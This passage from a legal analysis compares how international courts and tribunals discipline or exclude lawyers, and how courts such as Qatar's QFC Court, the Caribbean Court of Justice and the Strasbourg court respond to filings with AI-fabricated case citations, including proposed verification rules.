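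### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has something much closer to a bar's disciplinary system. In December 2005, its member states adopted a Code of Professional Conduct for counsel, which applies to defence lawyers and lawyers acting for states, victims or witnesses, among others. The ICC's *How is the disciplinary procedure conducted?* sets out the steps.

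1. The judges hearing the case, the Prosecutor or anyone whose rights or interests the conduct may have affected can complain to the Registry. The Registrar can also start a complaint.
2. A Commissioner, whom the court's Presidency appoints for a single four-year term, receives the complaint. If it meets the formal requirements, the lawyer has 60 days to respond and must mention any disciplinary case at home.
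3. The Commissioner dismisses the complaint or investigates it, and may try to arrange a settlement.
4. If the case goes ahead, a Disciplinary Board of three hears it, normally in public.
5. The board gives a written, reasoned and public decision.
6. The lawyer or the Commissioner can appeal on the facts or the law within 30 days, to an Appeals Board of five.

The lawyer can have their own counsel, see all the evidence and the Commissioner's report, and question witnesses. They can also stay silent, although the board may draw conclusions from that.

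The board's membership is a sensible answer to the split between court and bar. As the International Criminal Court's *Elections of Members of the ICC Disciplinary Organs* explains, the lawyers entitled to practise before the court elect two members. The authority that regulates the accused lawyer at home appoints the third for each case. When a decision becomes final, the court sends it to the same authority.

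The International Criminal Court's disciplinary board can admonish a lawyer, issue a public reprimand, impose a fine of up to €30,000, suspend the lawyer from practising before the court for up to two years, or ban the lawyer permanently. A permanent ban includes removal from the court's own list of counsel, but the lawyer could still practise at home unless the national authority also acted.

Misconduct under the code doesn't always require intent. It includes breaking any provision that imposes a substantial ethical or professional duty, and the definition mentions knowledge only where a lawyer helps someone else do wrong. A lawyer who carelessly filed invented cases could therefore face discipline if the board regarded checking that cases exist as such a duty.

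In April 2025 the ICC's board suspended a defence lawyer for 18 months for harassing members of her team, as Justice Info's *Harassment at the ICC* reports. It was the heaviest penalty the board had imposed in about a dozen cases since 2010, and the longest earlier suspension was three months. The Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion is longer still, even though the board said the harassment had caused "profound trauma" to the victims. But an ICC trial can be a lawyer's whole practice for years, so the shorter ban may have lost the defence lawyer more work.

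The ICC's process is slow. Fourteen former team members complained in April 2023, the Commissioner reported in July 2024, and the board decided in April 2025, almost two years after the complaint. In exceptional cases, the Commissioner can ask the trial judges to suspend a lawyer in the meantime if the alleged misconduct seriously harms the interests of justice.

ICC judges also have a smaller power of their own under Article 71 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. They can fine people who disrupt proceedings or deliberately disobey directions, or remove them from the courtroom. This power would probably not apply to a lawyer who filed false citations by mistake, but it might apply to one who ignored an order to correct them.

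### Courts with no rule on exclusion

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states. In *Into the Void* (2019), the London barristers Parlett and Sander wrote that no compulsory code of conduct bound the lawyers who appeared there. The court's Statute and Rules didn't require any qualifications either, so a state could send whomever it liked. Obreja found in the same year that the court's rules had no provision for excluding a lawyer.

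The International Court of Justice could adopt such a rule. Article 30 of its Statute lets it make rules for carrying out its functions, and it already issues practice directions to parties. But states might resent a court telling them who may speak for them, and any state that appears before it can dismiss a careless lawyer itself. An individual applicant in Strasbourg, however, may not learn of the problem until the judges have read the observations.

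Obreja also found no disciplinary rules at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the Americas. The nearest provision she identified was Article 59 of its rules, which lets the court give a party time to correct incomplete or illegible evidence and disregard the evidence if the party doesn't. By analogy, a lawyer who cited invented cases might get a deadline to replace them. That would be quick and inexpensive, but the lawyer would face no consequences beyond the extra work.

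The United Nations has two tribunals for employment disputes with its staff, the Dispute Tribunal and, above it, the Appeals Tribunal. Their statutes let them order a party who manifestly abuses the proceedings to pay costs, and refer cases to the Secretary-General so that the organisation can hold people accountable. The General Assembly approved a code of conduct for legal representatives in 2016. Neither statute expressly lets the judges ban a lawyer, and a costs order falls on the party rather than the lawyer.

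### Can arbitrators remove a lawyer?

In investment arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a state before arbitrators, usually three, whom the two sides help to choose. Many of these cases are heard under the ICSID Convention, a 1965 treaty that created a centre for them at the World Bank. The treaty has no provision on removing a lawyer from a case. Two tribunals considered, within two years of each other, whether arbitrators can nevertheless remove one.

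In *Hrvatska Elektroprivreda v. Slovenia*, Croatia's national electricity company was suing Slovenia. Shortly before the hearing, Slovenia disclosed that a London barrister, David Mildon, had joined its legal team. The company objected because he belonged to the same barristers' chambers as the president of the tribunal.

On 6 May 2008 the tribunal ruled that Mildon could take no further part in the case. It reasoned that a judicial body under international law has an inherent power to protect the integrity of its proceedings, even if no rule grants one. It also relied on the principle that a properly formed tribunal should keep the same members. If a party could hire any lawyer at any time, it could deliberately create a conflict of interest and force an arbitrator out.

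Schill (2017), in *International Courts and Tribunals as Regulators of Counsel Conduct*, cites this ruling alongside contempt judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, including one from 2000 against a defendant's former lawyer. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges had also relied on inherent powers, but theirs was a standing court set up by the UN Security Council, whereas arbitrators get their authority largely from the parties' consent.

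In January 2010, the tribunal in *Rompetrol v. Romania* was more doubtful that it had the power to remove a party's lawyer. Romania wanted the investor's new lead lawyer removed because he had recently worked at the same firm as the arbitrator the investor had appointed. The tribunal refused. It said that one would expect the rules to mention a power to override a party's choice of lawyer, and that if the power existed, arbitrators should use it only in extraordinary circumstances that truly affect the integrity of the process. It suggested that *Hrvatska* might be better understood as a penalty for late disclosure.

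The two tribunals disagree more about where the power to remove a lawyer comes from than about results. The *Rompetrol* view seems safer for a body whose decisions are hard to appeal, but arbitrators with no such power couldn't stop the tactic that worried the *Hrvatska* tribunal. Neither case involved dishonest or careless work. False citations probably wouldn't meet the *Rompetrol* standard, because arbitrators can look up the cases, ignore the false ones and make the responsible side pay for the wasted time. Any removal would also end with the case, since each tribunal exists for one dispute.

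### Rule 44D compared

| Court | Who decides | Which cases | Maximum length | Right to be heard | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, Rule 44D | President, on a Chamber's proposal | All | None | Yes, with no right to a hearing | Request to the President to restore rights |
| EU Court of Justice and General Court | Judges hearing the case | One | Rest of the case | Yes | The judges may rescind the order |
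| ICC, disciplinary code | Disciplinary Board of three | All | Two years, or a permanent ban | Yes, at a hearing | Appeal to a board of five |
| International Court of Justice | No exclusion rule in 2019 | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Inter-American Court | No exclusion rule in 2019 | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| UN Dispute and Appeals Tribunals | No express power | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
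| Investment tribunals | The arbitrators, if they have the power | One | Rest of the case | Yes, in practice | No separate appeal |

Rule 44D is much broader than the Luxembourg rules, and only the ICC's code is comparably broad. The President can also exclude a lawyer for any length of time, whereas the ICC's board has no option between two years and a permanent ban.

Rule 44D is weakest in its provision for review. If the Strasbourg President excludes a lawyer for life, the lawyer can only ask the President's office to reconsider. At the ICC, a lawyer facing a €500 fine can appeal to five people who had no part in the first decision. The ICC also guarantees the lawyer access to the evidence, which Rule 44D doesn't expressly do.

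Rule 44D also does less for clients than the Luxembourg rules, because it doesn't pause the case while they find a new lawyer.

The Court could let an excluded lawyer appeal to a few judges from outside the Chamber. Exclusions have been so rare that these appeals would take very little of its time. Given the Court's backlog, copying the whole ICC system would be a mistake if each case took two years and several days of hearings.

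## AI-drafted filings at other international courts and tribunals

Courts use disciplinary powers only after receiving a bad filing. Some have also issued rules on using AI to prepare filings, and a court in Qatar did so because of an incident much like the Romanian one.

### Two invented cases in Qatar

The Qatar Financial Centre Civil and Commercial Court (the QFC Court) hears disputes connected with a business zone in Doha. It is a Qatari court rather than one set up by treaty between several states, but it is also known as the Qatar International Court and has foreign judges. Its president, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, formerly the most senior judge in England and Wales, set out what happened in the court's *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025).

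Sheppard, who had no lawyer, was suing Jillion over his employment. On the afternoon of 29 September 2025, a lawyer practising in Dubai emailed the court to ask for more time to file Jillion's defence, because the company's principal was in hospital. He cited what looked like two of the court's own decisions, *Al Khor International School v. Gulf Contracting Co.* and *Doha Bank v. KPMG*, but neither exists. Less than four hours later he cited *Doha Bank* again for an unrelated point, that the court should interpret its jurisdiction narrowly.

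Sheppard could not find *Doha Bank*. At 6:01 the next morning he asked the court to make the company supply the case's neutral citation, the reference number a court gives each judgment. The lawyer then sent a revised submission that again relied on both cases. By 8:52 the Registry had ordered him to produce copies of both that day.

He replied that he could not access the judgments on the court's website and asked the court to disregard them. The Registry again demanded the copies or, failing that, a signed explanation. He signed a statement blaming copy-and-paste errors and incomplete databases. When the Registry asked where he had found the cases, he sent screenshots of a Google search. The QFC Court's *Annual Review 2025* identifies the source as Google AI, so he may not have used a chatbot. The Crown prosecutor in England seems to have found her false case the same way.

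Contempt in this court requires intention. Thomas wrote that by the second half of 2025 no lawyer could doubt the need to check a case supplied by AI, and that citing one unchecked would ordinarily be reckless. He found that this lawyer's conduct went beyond recklessness, because the lawyer told the Registry he couldn't access the judgments and admitted where they came from only after two more demands. Thomas therefore treated the conduct as intentional and found him in contempt.

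This reasoning is stronger for the evasive replies than for the original citations. The lawyer's statements to the Registry on 30 September are weak evidence of what he knew the previous afternoon. But the rule covers giving the court false or misleading information, and the replies could fit that description on their own.

The lawyer received no further penalty. Thomas considered the apology and the published judgment enough, and after "very considerable hesitation" he left out the lawyer's name. He thought naming him would be too harsh because this was the court's first such case and because of the nature and size of the legal profession in the Gulf states. The Strasbourg court has not explained why it did not name its lawyer, who probably belongs to the Iași bar, but it may have had a similar reason.

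The court in Qatar therefore found intent but did not ban the Dubai lawyer, while the European Court of Human Rights banned the Romanian lawyer for two years without publishing a finding of intent. The scale of the errors explains some of the difference. The Dubai lawyer cited two invented authorities in short procedural emails, and an unrepresented opponent noticed within a day. The Romanian lawyer made numerous errors in the main written argument of a human rights case.

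### The EU courts, the United Nations and arbitration

No AI-fabricated citation seems to have become public at the EU courts in Luxembourg, the Unified Patent Court or the UN Dispute Tribunal. This is weak evidence that none has been filed, because judges can ignore a false reference without mentioning it. Invented cases could also easily go unreported in arbitrations, which are usually confidential.

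In *Kebede v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), the UN Dispute Tribunal dealt with a lawyer's false statement of fact. Kebede, a supply assistant in Addis Ababa who represented himself, challenged the UN's refusal to promote him. The UN's lawyer told the tribunal that nobody on the interview panel had dealt with Kebede before. When the judge ordered the panel's report, the lawyer filed it with the members' names blacked out. A second order produced the names, and two of the four members had a history of disputes with Kebede.

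The judge applied a code of conduct that requires lawyers and people representing themselves to act honestly, candidly and in good faith. He referred the lawyer to the Secretary-General and to the lawyer's national bar. The tribunal's statute doesn't mention bans, but the judge held that courts have inherent power to control who may appear as a representative. He gave the lawyer until 1 September 2025 to argue against being barred from future cases. He noted in a footnote that the tribunal cannot bar people who represent themselves, because they have their own rights to protect.

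A duty of honesty fits this case better than it fits AI errors because, unlike the Strasbourg duty of prudence, it does not cover honest carelessness. The judge said he should have been able to accept the lawyer's statement as true. The same applies to citations, since a court that has to look up every reference loses much of the benefit of having lawyers.

### Rules written for AI

Courts have mostly regulated AI through "scattered practice directions and ad hoc guidance", according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. Practice directions are a court's instructions on how to conduct cases before it. The post contrasts this approach with draft regulations that India's Supreme Court issued in June 2026.

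Since 8 July 2026, courts in Trinidad and Tobago have required people to disclose that they used AI, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary*. Canada's Federal Court also requires a declaration.

The Caribbean Court of Justice requires disclosure of AI use only if the judges ask for it. The court, based in Trinidad, is the final court of appeal for several Caribbean states and rules on the treaty behind the Caribbean Community, a regional bloc. In *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Court Proceedings* (2025), it allows AI for drafting and basic research but requires lawyers to have citations "independently verified using reliable sources". The judges may ask which parts of a submission AI influenced and how the user checked them. AI may not write or rephrase witness evidence. If someone breaches the rules, the court can order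 costs, reject the document or give it less weight.

The Caribbean direction forbids users to put confidential information into "open source" AI tools, which presumably means public chatbots. Read literally, this would prevent a law firm from putting such information into an open-source model run on its own computers, where the information would stay within the firm, but would allow the firm to put it into a closed product such as ChatGPT. The direction also recommends secure platforms, which suggests that the drafters did not intend this result.

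Qatar's rules came less than two months after the *Sheppard* judgment. Under the QFC Court's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), users must check all citations against "primary sources or recognised legal databases". They need not disclose that they used AI unless the court asks. If it does, they must be able to identify the AI-generated parts and explain the checks, under oath if necessary. The court will disregard submissions that contain fictitious cases. It can also order costs, refer a lawyer to a regulator or start contempt proceedings. Thomas had warned in the judgment that penalties would include naming the lawyer or firm, but the direction does not list this penalty.

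The QFC Court's *Practice Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that users should keep clear records of how they verified AI-generated content. It also encourages openness about AI use, so the two documents differ slightly on disclosure.

According to a passage published by Derecho Artificial (2026), the form for seeking judicial review in the UK's Upper Tribunal now requires a lawyer to sign a statement of truth confirming that each cited authority exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the point for which it is cited. A lawyer who signs without checking has made a false statement to the tribunal as well as a research mistake.

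A court could also require each filing to include a copy of every authority cited, or a link to it. Neither the Caribbean nor the Qatari rules require this. Judges have instead demanded copies once they had doubts, as the Qatari Registry did. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi*, the Federal Court of Canada ordered a man without a lawyer to produce the decision he had cited as *Fontaine v Canada*, 2004 FC 1777, and to address the court's AI rules if he had used AI. The case did not exist, and Charlotin records that the man had not made the required declaration. The court removed his filing and ordered him to pay C$500 in costs.

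General duties of competence and prudence were enough for the Court to exclude the Romanian lawyer after the filing, but a specific rule could require lawyers to take steps before they file.

### Which rule would have caught the Romanian errors?

The table shows how each approach would deal with the three kinds of error the European Court of Human Rights listed, assuming the lawyer does only what the rule requires.

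| Requirement | Invented case | Invented paragraph | Real case that does not support the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Not caught, though the court may look harder | Same | Same |
| Sign that each authority exists and supports the point | Caught before filing | Caught if the citation includes the paragraph | Caught if the lawyer reads it properly |
| Link each case to HUDOC | Caught before filing | Often missed | Missed |
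| Copy out each cited paragraph from HUDOC | Caught before filing | Caught before filing | Visible to anyone who reads the extract |
| General duty of competence | Caught if the lawyer checks | Same | Same |

Disclosure is the weakest of these. If the Romanian lawyer had declared that she used AI, the Registry would have known to check her references, but it would still have had to do the work. As more lawyers use AI, declarations will also become less useful for deciding which filings to check first, and they won't help at all if nearly every filing carries one. Honest lawyers may even attract closer scrutiny than those who say nothing. Choi's case shows that someone who files an invented authority may also skip the declaration.

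The power to demand an explanation later is more useful. The Chamber had to infer from the repeated errors that the lawyer had not checked certain references at all. Under a rule like Qatar's, it could have asked for her record of checks. A list of references and the dates she opened them would not have disclosed anything confidential about her clients. She could have made up such a list afterwards, but that would have been a deliberate lie, which is much more serious than poor research.

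A certificate works only if the lawyer takes it seriously, and the two local lawyers in *Withers* signed filings they had not read. A general statement at the end of a form encourages lawyers to do the same. The Upper Tribunal's version is better because lawyers must confirm separately that each authority exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports the point for which it is cited. These three requirements closely match the Romanian lawyer's errors.

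Links and extracts can be checked without relying on anyone's promise. A lawyer who looks for the HUDOC page of an invented judgment won't find one, and will discover that the judgment doesn't exist. Copies are less reliable, and a link to the Court's own database would be much harder to fake. In *Mata*, the lawyer was ordered to provide copies and filed text that ChatGPT had written.

The best rule for Strasbourg would therefore probably be to require a HUDOC link for every cited case and an annex with the text of each cited paragraph. Hypothetically, if observations cite 20 cases and each link and extract takes two minutes, this adds 40 minutes to a job that should already include reading the passages. The annex would save the judges and the other side time. It would not stop a determined lawyer from pasting in irrelevant paragraphs, but anyone reading them could see that they did not support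 the argument.

### People without lawyers

These rules are harder to follow for people who have no legal training. The QFC Court applies the same checking duties to litigants and lawyers. The Caribbean Court of Justice has a separate paragraph making people who represent themselves responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces, but lawyers have a similar duty because another paragraph requires everyone to check AI output against authoritative texts. The Upper Tribunal's certificate, as quoted, applies only to legal representatives.

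In Strasbourg, the burden of a certification rule would depend mainly on the stage at which it applied. Applicants normally have a lawyer by the time observations are due, so a rule for observations would affect few people without one. A rule for the application form would affect many more, and could seriously harm them. The Court normally won't examine an incomplete application, so someone who forgot to sign a certificate might lose the case before a judge had read it, especially if the time limit ran out before they could apply again.

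Language is another obstacle, because a Romanian applicant may fill in the form in Romanian, but many of the Court's judgments exist only in English or French. The applicant could confirm on HUDOC that a case exists but be unable to tell whether a paragraph in it supports the complaint. If the Court asked such applicants to certify that it does, many would sign without being able to check. The Court could instead advise people without lawyers to cite only cases they have read.

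People without lawyers also benefit when strict rules bind their opponents. In Qatar, Sheppard had to search for a precedent that did not exist, and it helped that the court's case law is small and freely searchable. An applicant in Strasbourg always faces a government, whose lawyers can use chatbots too. A rule on links and extracts should cover both sides, because an unrepresented applicant is least able to discover that the state has cited an invented authority.

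### Checking citations at the moment of filing

The Court could also run an automated check itself. When observations arrive, a program would compare their citations with HUDOC and send the filer a list of any it could not match.

The main problem is false alarms, because even careful people make small citation mistakes. Thomas's judgment on invented cases misspells the London Borough of Haringey as "Harringay" when it cites *Ayinde*. The Qatari guidance on checking citations refers to the accompanying practice direction, which is headed No. 1 of 2026, as No. 2. A program that required exact matches would reject both references. One that relied on the case number would accept the first but would have to treat the second as an error or a different document.

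The Court could probably cope with the false alarms, based on a rough calculation. Chambers decided 1,179 applications in 2025. If both sides filed observations in each, with 20 Strasbourg citations per filing, and the program wrongly flagged 2% of those citations, it would produce about 940 false alarms a year. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 79 hours, or two weeks of one person's time. Apart from the number of applications, these figures are invented, and the true total would be lower where Chambers join several applications and the parties file once. The filers could also resolve most of the flags themselves.

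The program should not reject a filing automatically. Observations have deadlines, and an applicant should not lose the right to reply because HUDOC was slow or lacked a genuine decision. It would be fairer to accept the document and give the filer a few days to correct or explain each flagged citation.

A check of this kind would still have missed the real cases that contradicted the Romanian lawyer's argument. It could even make such errors harder to notice, because judges might be less careful after seeing a clean report. Lawyers could also feed the report back to a chatbot and ask for replacements until every reference passed, which would leave real citations that nobody had read.

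### When the court itself uses AI

Judges and their staff can make the same mistakes as lawyers. In July 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a case about the drug company CorMedix after the defendant's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. Charlotin lists one fabricated case, several false quotations and two misrepresented decisions, and attributes them to ChatGPT. The judge later told a congressional inquiry that an intern was responsible. Also in July 2025, a judge in Mississippi replaced an order containing errors that Charlotin traces to the AI search tool Perplexity. The judge first called them clerical errors and later blamed his law clerk.

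Arbitrators face a similar risk. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious fabrications. False citations are easy to prove, but a decision written mostly by AI may contain nothing that a reader could look up and disprove.

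International courts are also adopting AI tools. The Caribbean Court of Justice agreed to be the first court to use Aida, an AI research assistant developed by a regional justice agency, according to South Florida Caribbean News' *Caribbean Court of Justice and CAJS Launch Breakthrough AI Collaboration*. Such tools can still cite a real judgment for a claim that the judgment does not contain.

An error by the Strasbourg Court would be most dangerous in single-judge decisions, which are its least visible. These decisions are final, contain only summary reasons and do not appear on HUDOC. Lawyers and scholars read Chamber judgments closely, and a party can ask for a case to go to the Grand Chamber. In New Jersey, the defendant's lawyers could identify the false authorities because the judge had printed them in his opinion. If a single judge in Strasbourg rejected an application after reading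 a faulty AI summary, the applicant would have no comparable text in which to find the error and could not appeal. If the Court used AI at that stage, a person would need to check the summary against the application before the judge signed the decision.
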